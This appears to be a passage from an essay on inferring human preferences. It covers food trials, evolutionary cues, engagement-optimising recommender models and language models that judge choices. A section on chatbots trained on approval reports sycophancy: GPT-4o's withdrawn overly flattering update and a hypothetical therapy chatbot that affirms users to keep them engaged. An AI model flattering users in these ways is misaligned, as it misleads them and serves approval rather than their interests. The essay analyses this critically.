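Researchers can test this directly with food by giving people both ultra-processed and less processed kinds. Ultra-processed foods, such as sweets, mass-produced bread and many breakfast cereals, are industrial products that combine extracts of other foods with additives. *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) mentions the suggestion that manufacturers engineer these foods to have "supernormal appetitive properties".

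Researchers admitted 20 adults to a hospital ward for four weeks. Each person ate an ultra-processed diet and an unprocessed diet for two weeks each, in random order. The researchers served about twice as much food as people needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. The two menus offered the same calories and nearly the same amounts of sugar, fat, salt and fiber. People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one, about a fifth more. They gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed diet.

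Later trials mostly point the same way, though the effects vary a lot. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight*, Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) gave 55 adults in England each kind of diet for eight weeks, with both diets following official advice on healthy eating. People lost 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. *Eating less ultraprocessed food supports healthier ageing, new research shows*, a Down To Earth article by one of the researchers, describes a study of Americans aged 65 and over. They ate fewer calories when ultra-processed food made up less than 15% of their diet, but the comparison was with whatever they usually ate.

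Two other trials got very different results. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* describes a Japanese trial in which men ate 813.5 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, but the trial had only nine participants, who spent one week on each diet. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* describes a trial with 43 men that found no significant difference in calories. Those men lived at home, and the researchers had no objective check on what they ate.

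Some of the extra eating may come from texture. In the trial by Hall and colleagues, people ate the ultra-processed meals faster, at 48 calories a minute against 31 for the unprocessed meals. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) compared two ultra-processed diets, one with textures that people eat quickly and one with textures that slow them down. Eating speed affected how many calories people took in over the two weeks. *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, an 11-day trial, also found that people ate less when the texture slowed them down, and they didn't make up for it later.

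This weakens the comparison with Tinbergen's eggs. The blue egg attracted the birds, but soft food may just let people eat more before they feel full.

### Did people like the food more?

The trial by Hall and colleagues gives no good evidence that people ate 508 more calories a day because they liked the food more. On a 100-point scale, participants' average pleasantness ratings for the two diets differed by only 4.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. With 20 people, though, the trial can't rule out a real gap of up to about 11 points.

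Dicken and colleagues found a small difference in how participants rated the two diets. Overall ratings were about equal, but participants gave the minimally processed diet lower marks for flavor and taste, and for delivery and preparation. Ten people dropped out while on the minimally processed diet and none while on the ultra-processed one. A learner given only the dropout data would infer a strong preference for ultra-processed food. But on the minimally processed diet, cravings for savory food fell more and people found it easier to resist the food they craved most.

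The learner's conclusion depends on how it measures pleasure. According to *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods*, researchers measure a food's palatability by asking people how pleasant it is and by how much of it they eat. By the second measure, the ultra-processed diet was more palatable simply because people ate more of it.

The equal ratings are compatible with people mainly wanting pleasure. If two meals are equally pleasant per bite but one fills people up more slowly, someone who wants pleasure will eat more of that one because it stays pleasant for longer. The trials can't rule this out, but they don't support it over the simpler explanation that people stop eating when they feel full, and that soft, calorie-dense food makes them feel full too late.

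### Three things a person eating cake might want

The sweet taste is the cue. Nourishment is the evolutionary target, meaning the result that made a liking for the cue useful to our ancestors. The personal aim is whatever the person herself is trying to get. Suppose Mara's aim is to celebrate her birthday with friends. The three readings of her cake then give different predictions about what else she would value:

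| What the learner thinks she wants | Cake made with a zero-calorie sweetener | A tasteless capsule with a day's nutrients | The same cake, eaten alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sweet taste | As good as sugar | Worthless | Just as good |
| Nourishment | Much less good | As good as a meal | Just as good |
| A celebration with friends | As good as sugar | Worthless | Worthless |

Sweeteners are a fairly clean test of whether people want the calories that sweetness used to signal. People who drink diet cola know that it has almost no calories, and that is usually why they choose it. If a learner scored drinks on sweetness and calories, it would infer a positive weight on sweetness and a negative weight on calories for someone who preferred diet cola to both water and ordinary cola.

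Contraception is a similar case. The desire for sex evolved because it led to descendants, and couples who use contraception want sex without conceiving. But this doesn't show that they want only a physical sensation, since they may also want to be close to each other. They may even want children in a few years, in which case having descendants is one of their aims too, though for their own reasons.

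Appetite sometimes stays closer to its evolutionary target than these cases suggest. Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data from the hospital ward in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*. At meals on the unprocessed diet, people ate 57% more food by weight than on the ultra-processed diet, but 330 fewer calories a day. They left steak, pasta and cream on their plates and ate large portions of fruit and vegetables, which supplied many of the vitamins and minerals in that diet. On the ultra-processed diet, the richest sources of vitamin A were pancakes and French toaster sticks, so people could get vitamins and calories from the same food.

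Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that people partly seek out the vitamins and minerals they need. Their evidence is a reanalysis of data that other researchers collected for a different question, and it doesn't show how such an appetite would work. If they are right, part of Mara's appetite follows nourishment more closely than her sweet tooth does. That wouldn't make vitamins her aim, because she could be drawn to spinach without knowing it contains any.

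### Why the evolutionary target is the wrong reward

A learner can't separate people's errors from their preferences using behavior alone, but evolution might seem to offer an outside standard. On this view, hunger exists to get people fed, so eating after they are fed is a malfunction, and the learner can correct for it.

The trouble is that the standard describes why people came to have a desire, which needn't be their own purpose. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who wrote that organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Natural selection can't adjust what an individual does in a particular situation. It can only leave her with responses that worked for her ancestors. If taste adjusted to promote fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start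 to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the example of a screwdriver. Its designer meant it to turn screws, but it doesn't contain that purpose and won't reshape itself to fit a different screw. Taste buds don't contain the purpose of feeding anyone either, and because they had no designer, that purpose never existed in any mind.

The human case is more complicated than the screwdriver because people plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of someone getting Swiss cheese from the fridge and eating it. Evolution gave her hunger rather than that specific behavior, and she worked out what to do about it. Her planning serves the hunger and whatever else she cares about, and it can work directly against passing on her genes, as when someone plans never to have children.

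Some people object that this is a false choice, because animals do act to maximize their expected fitness and do so by running adaptations, with expectations fitted to a world that no longer exists. That may be a good way to explain where behavior comes from. But it would apply equally to a man who has ten children and a man who has a vasectomy, so it doesn't help the learner find out what either of them wants.

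A learner with the evolutionary target in its reward function would often be wrong about what people want. It would count contraception and diet cola as errors. It also couldn't treat nourishment as the final goal, because nourishment matters in evolutionary terms only as a way to leave descendants. It would have to regard adopting an unrelated child as wasted effort, and it might encourage a man who wanted no family to donate sperm as often as possible. People would object to this, and their objections are good evidence that they don't want the evolutionary target.

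Evolutionary history helps explain why the desire for sugar is so strong and why it persists after someone has eaten enough. But it can't show that the desire is a mistake, because the desire for sex with contraception has the same kind of history and most people who have that desire don't regret it.

### The forged letter

People seem content with sweetness that doesn't nourish them, which suggests that they want the cue itself. In other cases, they want what the cue used to signal. Suppose a widow finds a letter in which her husband says how happy he was with her. She reads it every evening for a year, then learns that a kind neighbor forged it. She would probably put the letter away, even though the words haven't changed. Similarly, a man who learns that his closest friend was an actor paid to spend time with him would not think that he had still enjoyed the real benefits of friendship.

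These people wanted the thing itself and valued the letter and the company as signs of it. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues more generally that people mostly value latent variables, which are things they infer but never directly observe. The widow sees ink, infers her husband's feelings, and values those feelings. People also value the happiness of strangers they will never meet, even though that happiness can't affect anything they see. de Font-Reaulx likewise defines a person's values over outcomes in the world, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome.

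Wentworth shows what goes wrong when a learner misses this. Suppose an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds, some with a genocide in a remote country, and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if they notice mass graves in the pictures, but otherwise they don't react to the genocide. The AI may conclude that people prefer not to hear about genocides when they happen. In the same way, a learner that thought the widow wanted the experience of reading would try to give her more convincing forgeries.

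A learner can't tell whether people want the cue or what it used to signal just by watching their choices more closely. People act on what they believe, so someone who wants her friend to be sincere and someone who only wants to believe it behave alike as long as they believe it. A hedonist can therefore say that perhaps the widow only ever wanted the comfort of the belief, and that she puts the forged letter away because it no longer comforts her.

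People who want the comfort and people who want the truth might act differently when they can check. A woman who wants only the comfortable belief has little reason to ask a handwriting expert about the letter, since the answer could take the comfort away. A woman who wants to know that her husband loved her may ask. Checking doesn't prove that someone wants the truth, because some people would check out of curiosity or because doubt is unpleasant. But people do check up on friends and partners, often expecting to be hurt by what they find, and this is some evidence against the view that they want only the good feeling.

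Wentworth also raises a problem that checking can't solve, because some of the things people value don't exist. His example is someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. The learner can't make ghosts happy, and convincing the person that the ghosts are happy would be deception.

### Telling people that the cue is empty

These cases suggest a test that a learner could apply. It tells the person that the cue no longer comes with what it used to signal, or looks for cases where she found this out, and sees whether her behavior changes:

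| The cue | What she learns | Likely reaction | What it suggests she wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet drink | It has no calories | Keeps drinking it | The taste |
| Sex | It won't lead to a child | Carries on | Pleasure or closeness, not descendants |
| Letter from her husband | A neighbor wrote it | Puts it away | His affection |
| Admiring comments on her posts | A program wrote them | Probably posts less | People's approval |
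| Slot machine | It pays out less than it takes in | Often keeps playing | Unclear |

The test works only when a cue no longer comes with what it used to signal. Cake still provides the calories that sweetness used to signal, and in larger amounts, but most people in rich countries already get enough calories. The useful thing to tell them would be that they don't need the cake, and most people who overeat have already heard that.

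Slot machines are harder still, because players generally know that the machine wins on average. If they keep playing, the table's logic implies that they never wanted the money and only like the lights and spinning reels. But the most common reason gamblers gave the Gambling Commission was the chance of winning big money. They may know the odds and still give too much weight to a tiny chance of a jackpot. Some may want the hope itself, as when someone buys a lottery ticket to daydream about for a week. Wanting that hope is different from wanting the lights or the money, because the hope depends on a real chance of winning.

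The test also assumes that what Mara knows can change what she does. But a craving can persist without any expectation of pleasure, and it may also persist when she knows that the machine is a bad bet. Suppose the learner starts out thinking it equally likely that she wants the money or the game itself, and then tells her the odds. The probability that she keeps playing is 90% if she wants the game, but only 10% if she wants the money and can act on the news. If she keeps playing, the learner becomes 90% sure that she wants the game. Now suppose that half of the people who want the money have a craving that the news doesn't affect, so they also keep playing 90% of the time. Then her playing raises the learner's confidence only to about 64%. If she already knew the odds, the learner should stay at 50%.

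Stopping is better evidence than continuing. In the version with cravings, if Mara quits after hearing the odds, the learner should be about 83% sure that she wanted the money. So a learner could trust the test when behavior changes and be much more cautious when it doesn't. For example, the man with the paid friend may keep seeing him after learning the truth because he is lonely and has nobody else. It would be wrong to infer that he doesn't care about real friendship.

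A better test would let people choose between the real thing and the empty cue at the same price, and in advance, when they feel no craving. The lonely man could choose between another hour with the actor and an hour with someone who likes him. Mara could choose in the morning between two identical machines for that evening, one paying real money and the other paying tokens she can't exchange. If she doesn't mind which one she gets, the money isn't what attracts her. If she insists on real money, the learner still has to work out whether she wants the winnings or the hope of winning.

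Sometimes people learn that something they cared about never existed. Say Mara believes that a machine that hasn't paid out for hours is "due", and then learns that no machine is ever due. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a follow-up to Wentworth's post, Abram Demski considers people who have built their morality around pleasing their ancestors' ghosts and then learn that ghosts don't exist. They might keep their values and drop the explanation. They might drop every value they had explained by ghosts, including honesty and family, and keep only things like physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they might try to work out which values they would have held anyway.

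Demski argues that people who dropped everything but pleasure and beauty wouldn't trust their own first reaction, and would want time and help to think about it. A learner watching them might still take that reaction as showing what they really wanted. If Mara shrugs at the news and keeps playing that night, the learner has seen only her first reaction.

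## What feeds and chatbots trained on use infer about their users

Companies already run systems that learn from little more than people's first reactions. Recommender systems, which pick what appears in a social media feed or a list of suggested videos, learn mostly from clicks, likes and watch time.

A typical recommender system predicts the chance that a user will like an item, comment on it and so on, multiplies each prediction by a weight, and adds up the results. The total serves as a reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) describe this formula in *CTRL-Rec* and note that companies usually set the weights by testing different versions on different users. Companies also run surveys and offer buttons for seeing less of something, but these produce very little data compared with clicks, so the systems mostly rely on revealed preference.

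These systems may also lean toward impulse without anyone intending it. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that fast emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and vary less from person to person. This makes them easier to predict, so a system trained to predict behavior will learn them best. The paper supports this claim by argument rather than experiment, but the claim fits the earlier point that a learner can predict people well and still misunderstand them.

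### The host who refills the bowl

Suppose a guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of chips. The host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she was hoping someone would take it away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to introduce a model of a company that wants only to make its users happy. They exclude greed to study what goes wrong when a well-meaning company misreads behavior.

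In their model, a user watches items one after another, and two systems control what she does. The impulsive system reacts to the current item. If the item appeals to it, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the deliberate system decides whether to stay. The deliberate system also decides whether to open the app at all, and it foresees that she may get stuck there. Four numbers describe her situation:

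- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate system while she is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could otherwise do with the time an item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that she still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive system, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. While she is interested, each item leaves her better off by v − W, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then she has had enough, but she can't leave until an item fails to hook her. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. So:

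items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If her welfare would be negative, she doesn't open the app. The company can observe how many items she watches but not her welfare.

Suppose an item is worth 3 to her, her time is worth 1, and q is 0.5. The table shows what happens as the company picks items with a stronger hook:

| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
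|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because she stays away | 0 |

If a company raised p gradually, the user's visits would grow from two items to six, and then she would quit. At p = 0.9, she would watch 11 items and end up 5 units worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the setting with the longest visits always leaves the user with zero welfare. They compare this with people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often the heaviest users.

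Longer visits can also benefit the user. If the company kept p at zero and found items that held her interest longer, raising q to 5/6, she would again watch six items per visit, but her welfare would be 12. A learner whose only data is that she watched six items can't determine whether she gained 12 units or nothing.

A hook isn't always harmful, either. Suppose items with a stronger hook are also better, so that each is worth 3 + 2p. Her welfare is then highest at p = 0.5, where she watches three items and gains 5 units, compared with 4 if there were no hook. Her visits are longest when p is about 0.88, where she watches about 9.5 items and gains nothing.

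Engagement can mislead even when the impulsive system plays no part. A user who wants to fix a tap might get one short video worth 5 units, or a series of duller ones worth 1.5 each, with q at 0.8. With the short video, the user watches one item per visit and has a welfare of 4, while with the series the user watches five and has a welfare of 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a company can safely maximize engagement if nothing on its app is very moreish and all items are worth about the same.

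The model simply assumes that the deliberate system's preferences are the real ones. This amounts to siding with the planner, a choice that designers face with present bias. The model also describes staying too long better than coming back too often. Mara's trouble starts when she opens the gambling site. In the model, the deliberate system makes that decision, so her 20 evenings would count as 20 considered judgments that the visit was worthwhile. It does allow for items that reach people through other apps before the deliberate system can refuse, and an advertisement on Mara's phone could work similarly.

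### Clues beyond the length of a visit

A company that suspects its content is moreish can also ask people how long they wanted to stay. In the model, they stay p/(1 − p) items longer than that. Allcott and colleagues estimated that 31% of phone app use is unwanted. If the same share applies to someone who wants two items, p is about 0.47.

Another clue is which users stay away. Making a feed or chatbot harder to put down drives off users who have better alternatives and lengthens everyone else's visits. A company that tracks only visit length will think things are going well, even though it has fewer visitors.

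Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest watching how people respond to changes in the app. A prompt to take a break should have little effect on someone who is still interested, but it gives someone who is merely hooked a chance to leave. If many people leave at the prompt, the content is probably moreish. Autoplay takes away that chance. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, gossip probably has the stronger hook.

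Even the number of suggestions matters, because each preview is another chance to hook the user. If each has a 10% chance of hooking her, ten have a 65% chance. But a longer list also gives the deliberate system better options, so the best length for the user balances the two effects. The length that maximizes engagement tends to be longer than that, although Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which it is shorter.

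All of these tests require assumptions about people's errors as well as data. The company has to assume, plausibly, that a break weakens impulse and that autoplay strengthens it.

### Enrichment and temptation

The length of a visit is a crude measure, and a learner could instead use which item a person picks and how she rates it afterward. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, built a recommender on the difference between the two. They give each item an enrichment, which is whatever the user genuinely wants from it, and a temptation, which is its immediate pull. A person picks the item with the highest choice score:

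choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much enrichment counts when she chooses. Her ratings follow the same formula with a higher λ, because Anwar and colleagues assume that people reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it. Suppose λ is 0.25 for Mara's choices and 0.75 for her ratings:

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
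|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Funny clips | 3 | 9 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

Mara picks the clips, but she would rate the documentary higher. If the learner had both scores and both values of λ, it could calculate each item's enrichment as (3 × rating score − choice score)/2, which gives 8 for the documentary and 3 for the clips. A learner with only her choices would conclude that she prefers the clips.

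This result depends mostly on the assumption about ratings. If λ were the same for choices and ratings, the ratings would add no information beyond the choices. If the learner instead assumed that ratings lean toward temptation, the same scores would give the documentary an enrichment of 2 and the clips an enrichment of 9. The numbers fit equally well with the two labels swapped. Anwar and colleagues have in effect supplied one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann hoped for, that the calmer judgment is closer to what the person wants.

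Knowing what enriches people isn't enough to help them, because they may ignore it. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from a DVD rental service and returned it unwatched four months later. A good recommendation therefore depends on what else the person could be doing. In one of the paper's examples, the alternative is online gambling. Suppose gambling has an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 8 for Mara, which makes its choice score 6.25. A lecture with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 2 scores only 3.75, so she would gamble instead. A popular science show with an enrichment of 6 and a temptation of 7 scores 6.75, so she would watch it. For a student who ought to be studying, the best recommendation may be something dull enough that he goes back to work.

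Anwar and colleagues prove that a system that knew all these values should recommend, at each step, the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that the person does something else. In practice, the system would have to estimate the values and ask people how worthwhile their other options are.

They tested the method on 1,000 simulated users, where it beat four simpler methods. When the alternatives off the platform were worse for people, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings alone, because it kept people on the platform.

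A second test used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. MovieLens has no record of which films people turned down, so Anwar and colleagues reconstructed plausible choices from the dates of the ratings. They assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment only, estimated each film's temptation, and simulated 50 rounds of viewing. The simulated users got more enrichment from their method than from recommendations based on ratings or clicks. But no real person watched a film because of these recommendations, and the simulated users followed the method's own assumptions about how people behave. The test shows that the method works if those assumptions are right, but it doesn't check them.

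### What people say they want in a feed

Evidence from real users is thinner but supports a similar conclusion. Smitha Milli and colleagues studied Twitter, now called X, in 2023. According to Anwar and colleagues' summary, people were more satisfied with political posts from accounts they had chosen to follow than with those selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking, and they felt fewer negative emotions. The ranking also selected more antisocial posts. People choose whom to follow fairly deliberately, so this is some evidence that the ranking served users' reactions better than their wishes. It isn't proof, because people sometimes want to read things that make them angry.

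In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Each first scrolled through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts for one minute, reacting as they normally would. Each then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, giving more coins to the kinds of post they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but hadn't reacted to reliable sources any more than to unreliable ones. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy theory post and then getting a flood of them. The researchers left out people who showed no gap between coins and reactions, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

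Carroll and colleagues tried a system that lets users ask for what they want in ordinary language. It adds a term to the usual formula that measures how well each item fits the request. A language model supplied 220,000 example judgments of how well films matched requests, and a smaller, faster model learned to imitate them. Users can make requests that apply only at certain times, such as no political content after 8pm. Mara could use a rule like that in the morning to limit what she sees in the evenings.

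Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, spent eight minutes with the system, which takes written requests, and eight minutes with ordinary filters for genre and decade. On 7-point scales, satisfaction with the recommendations averaged 5.7 with written requests and 4.9 without, and the sense of control averaged 5.4 and 4.4. People marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting with requests and 14% without, a difference that could be due to chance. In this small test, people got a feed closer to their wishes with no measurable drop in engagement. But film enthusiasts looking for something to watch have little reason to resist the recommendations, so the result may not apply to people who scroll late at night and wish they didn't.

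### Do stated preferences flatter the speaker?

People may ask for a feed that makes them look good, as with the public endorsements discussed earlier. A 20-year-old who gives her coins to a science journal may be trying to impress the researchers, in which case her clicks would be more accurate evidence of her preferences.

Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in their interviews by asking participants to build a feed for someone else. Each participant chose one of three invented people, such as an undecided 18-year-old who is cautious about political news, and arranged 15 posts for them. Participants again put trustworthy sources near the top. Their feeds were even less like an engagement-ranked feed than randomly ordered feeds were. This shows that people's preference for reliable news doesn't depend on defending their own habits. But people often recommend to others what they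 wouldn't choose themselves, so these feeds may reflect what participants think a feed ought to contain more than what they would enjoy.

Flattery would also distort Anwar and colleagues' method. Suppose Mara adds 2 points to the documentary's rating score because she thinks she ought to admire it. The learner multiplies the rating score by 1.5 to estimate enrichment, so it would overestimate the documentary's enrichment by 3 points.

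A learner can partly check for flattery by giving people what they asked for and finding out what they think of it afterward. If Mara asks for documentaries, watches them and privately rates them below the clips, her request was mistaken or made for show. If she never starts them, the evidence is ambiguous, as with the DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*. Its owner may have wanted only to be the kind of person who watches such films, or may have wanted to see it and kept finding something easier. The owner did watch it on the plane, which favors the second explanation a little, though people on long flights often watch films they wouldn't choose at home.

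The Letterboxd users got what they asked for and said they were more satisfied, which is evidence against pure flattery. The evidence is weak because they could see which version had the new feature and some knew the researchers personally.

### The work of correcting a feed

People can also try to correct a feed by refusing what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, worked out when this is worthwhile. Suppose someone wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. She listens longer when the singer is on, so a music service that maximizes listening time has a reason to play the singer. To change this, she has to reject the singer's songs when the service offers them, and go without music at that moment, so that the service learns she wants calm music.

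Suppose most other users do want the singer, so that the service starts out assuming that she does too. Shirali proves that refusing pays off only if she looks far enough ahead:

steps ahead > value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, she has to look more than 5 steps ahead, and if the singer is worth 9, more than 10. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead accepts everything the service plays, so its estimate of her goes uncorrected. This hurts people with a present bias, because those with the most to correct in their feeds are probably the least willing to give up something now to do it.

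A small button for showing disinterest makes the task easier. Suppose pressing it lowers her payoff by 1 unit and the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does. With values of 10 and 8, she needs to look only 3.5 steps ahead instead of 5. But Shirali assumes that users know exactly what they value and that the service understands their strategies. In practice, people rarely use such controls, and the controls often don't work when they do, according to research cited by Carroll and colleagues.

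### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbots trained on human feedback learn from approval, much as feeds learn from watch time. If 55% of people choose the more flattering of two answers, a chatbot that always gives the higher-scoring answer will flatter everyone, including the 45% who preferred the plainer one. Similarly, the noisily rational learner would offer Mara gambling every evening.

In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because the chatbot had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said the update had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, and that this had weakened the training that kept flattery in check. A trial with a small number of users before the release had gone well.

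This is a company's own account of one episode in which it changed several things at once. Still, it suggests that people can approve of each flattering answer yet object to a chatbot that always flatters. A learner that adds up approvals of single answers can't detect this. It's also possible that the people who complained were mostly not the ones who pressed thumbs-up.

The episode also raises doubts about the assumption that ratings are calmer than choices. Someone who rates a film the next day has had time to think about it, but someone who presses thumbs-up on a message that has just praised her business plan is reacting about as quickly as someone who clicks on a video. Shirali gives the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by affirming whatever they feel, although this delays their progress. Its users might well approve of every reply.

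### A taste for content

None of these systems has inferred that people want pleasure. Many recommenders describe each user and each item by a short list of numbers, then multiply the matching numbers and add the results to predict how much the item will appeal to the user. Anwar and colleagues do this too, with one list for enrichment and another for temptation. One number in a user's list might track a liking for slow films, but it needn't correspond to anything people have a word for. A system can use these numbers to predict that someone who watched four videos about sourdough will watch a fifth, without any information about whether she watches for pleasure, to learn to bake or to avoid going to bed.

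Content selected for engagement is also poor evidence for hedonism. The posts Twitter's ranking selected left people feeling worse, and Lerman lists envy, fear and outrage among the reactions such systems learn to provoke. These systems track something closer to wanting than to liking. Approval of a chatbot's answers comes closer to pleasure, since people enjoy being praised, but they also approve of answers that are correct or save them work, and they give the same thumbs-up in each case.

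A system may partly create the tastes it infers, because people can click only on what it shows them. Lerman describes an experiment called MusicLab in which people chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. The popular songs varied widely between groups with identical setups, and a song's quality predicted its popularity poorly. A system that treated downloads as a measure of taste would have inferred different tastes for each group.

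A record of clicks also can't establish that people *mainly* want pleasure, because, like Mara's month of bets, it leaves out the rest of their lives. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the company never observes W, the value of what a user could be doing instead. When Mara closes the app, the record shows that she left, but not whether she went to visit a sick friend, to work or to bed.

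## How language models judge whether a choice was a mistake

A record of clicks leaves out most of a person's life, but language models, the systems behind chatbots, have other evidence. They learn by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, including gamblers' accounts of regret, relapse and quitting. A model that predicts this text well has probably learned something about which choices people later call mistakes. So if a designer gives the model Mara's 30 evenings and asks what she wants, it already has a rationality model, though nobody wrote it down as a formula.

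A language model's judgments about mistakes could supply some of the assumptions that a learner can't get from behavior alone, but those judgments depend on what people happened to write. A contented gambler has less reason to write about gambling than someone who lost a house to it, so the model could overestimate how many gamblers want to stop. The text could also lead the model to underestimate how often people make mistakes. Liu, Geng and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024) that editors remove mistakes from books and news articles, which may give models too flattering a picture of how people think.

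### Gambles, candies and electric shocks

Liu and colleagues tested five models that were current in the spring of 2024. In the first test, the models had to predict which gamble a person would take when offered, for example, $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The researchers used 9,831 problems from a collection of 13,006, leaving out those that hid the probabilities or gave participants no feedback. At least 15 people had answered each problem.

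The researchers compared the predictions with people's real choices and with expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. Both options in the example have an expected value of $5. Someone who cares only about the average amount of money always takes the gamble with the higher expected value. Real people often choose differently. For instance, they tend to take long shots at a big win but choose the safer option when a gain is likely.

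In the second test, the models instead inferred preferences from choices. The test repeated a 2017 experiment by the psychologists Jern, Lucas and Kemp, in which people ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. Someone who chooses one red candy over a bag with a blue one and a green one probably likes red a lot. In another version the items were electric shocks, and choosing one shock over two reveals very little. The models compared the choices two at a time, and the researchers turned the results into a ranking.

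The table shows the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| | Predicted choices and expected value | Predicted choices and real choices | Inferred preferences and people's inferences (candies) | Inferred preferences and people's inferences (shocks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
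| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Every model expected people to be more rational than they were, since people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had done. Reasoning didn't help much. Without it, GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with real choices, compared with 0.64 with reasoning.

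The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. It described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", and a model that takes this literally will predict that the person chooses the option with the higher expected value.

The models' results look much better on the second test, but they have the same cause. People also expect others to be rational. In the candy version, people's rankings had a 0.98 correlation with those of a method that assumes the chooser is noisily rational and applies Bayes' theorem, as the learner in the earlier section did with Mara's month. So GPT-4o's inferences resemble people's partly because both overestimate how rational people are. A designer who checks a value learner by asking people whether its conclusions sound right may miss this error.

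### From losing money to wanting a thrill

If a language model interprets Mara's evenings as it interprets the candy choices, it will infer that she prefers gambling. It may also infer that she gambles for pleasure. Suppose she stakes £100 an evening on a slot machine that pays back 95% on average. She would lose an average of £5 an evening, so someone who wanted only money wouldn't play. A model that assumes she is rational has to conclude that the evening gives her something else worth at least £5 to her, and excitement is the obvious candidate. So a model that assumes people are rational can conclude from her losses that she wants pleasure, without any evidence about how gambling feels to her.

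The laboratory results may not carry over to addiction, though. The participants knew the odds, had no history with the gambles and presumably felt no craving for them. They mostly erred in weighing chances and payoffs, whereas Mara's error, if it is one, is giving in to an urge she disowns the next morning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that results from such abstract tasks may not generalize.

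The way a designer describes the case could also affect the model's judgment. A question about two gambles encourages a model to do arithmetic. But a story about a woman who gambles on 20 evenings and then bars herself from the site resembles thousands of accounts of addiction, so a model might immediately call her an addict. That could be correct, or it could be a stereotype that the model would apply to any frequent gambler.

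### Newer models

Several 2026 studies test newer models, but most look at what the models choose for themselves. This is only indirect evidence of what models assume about people, although Liu and colleagues got similar results for both.

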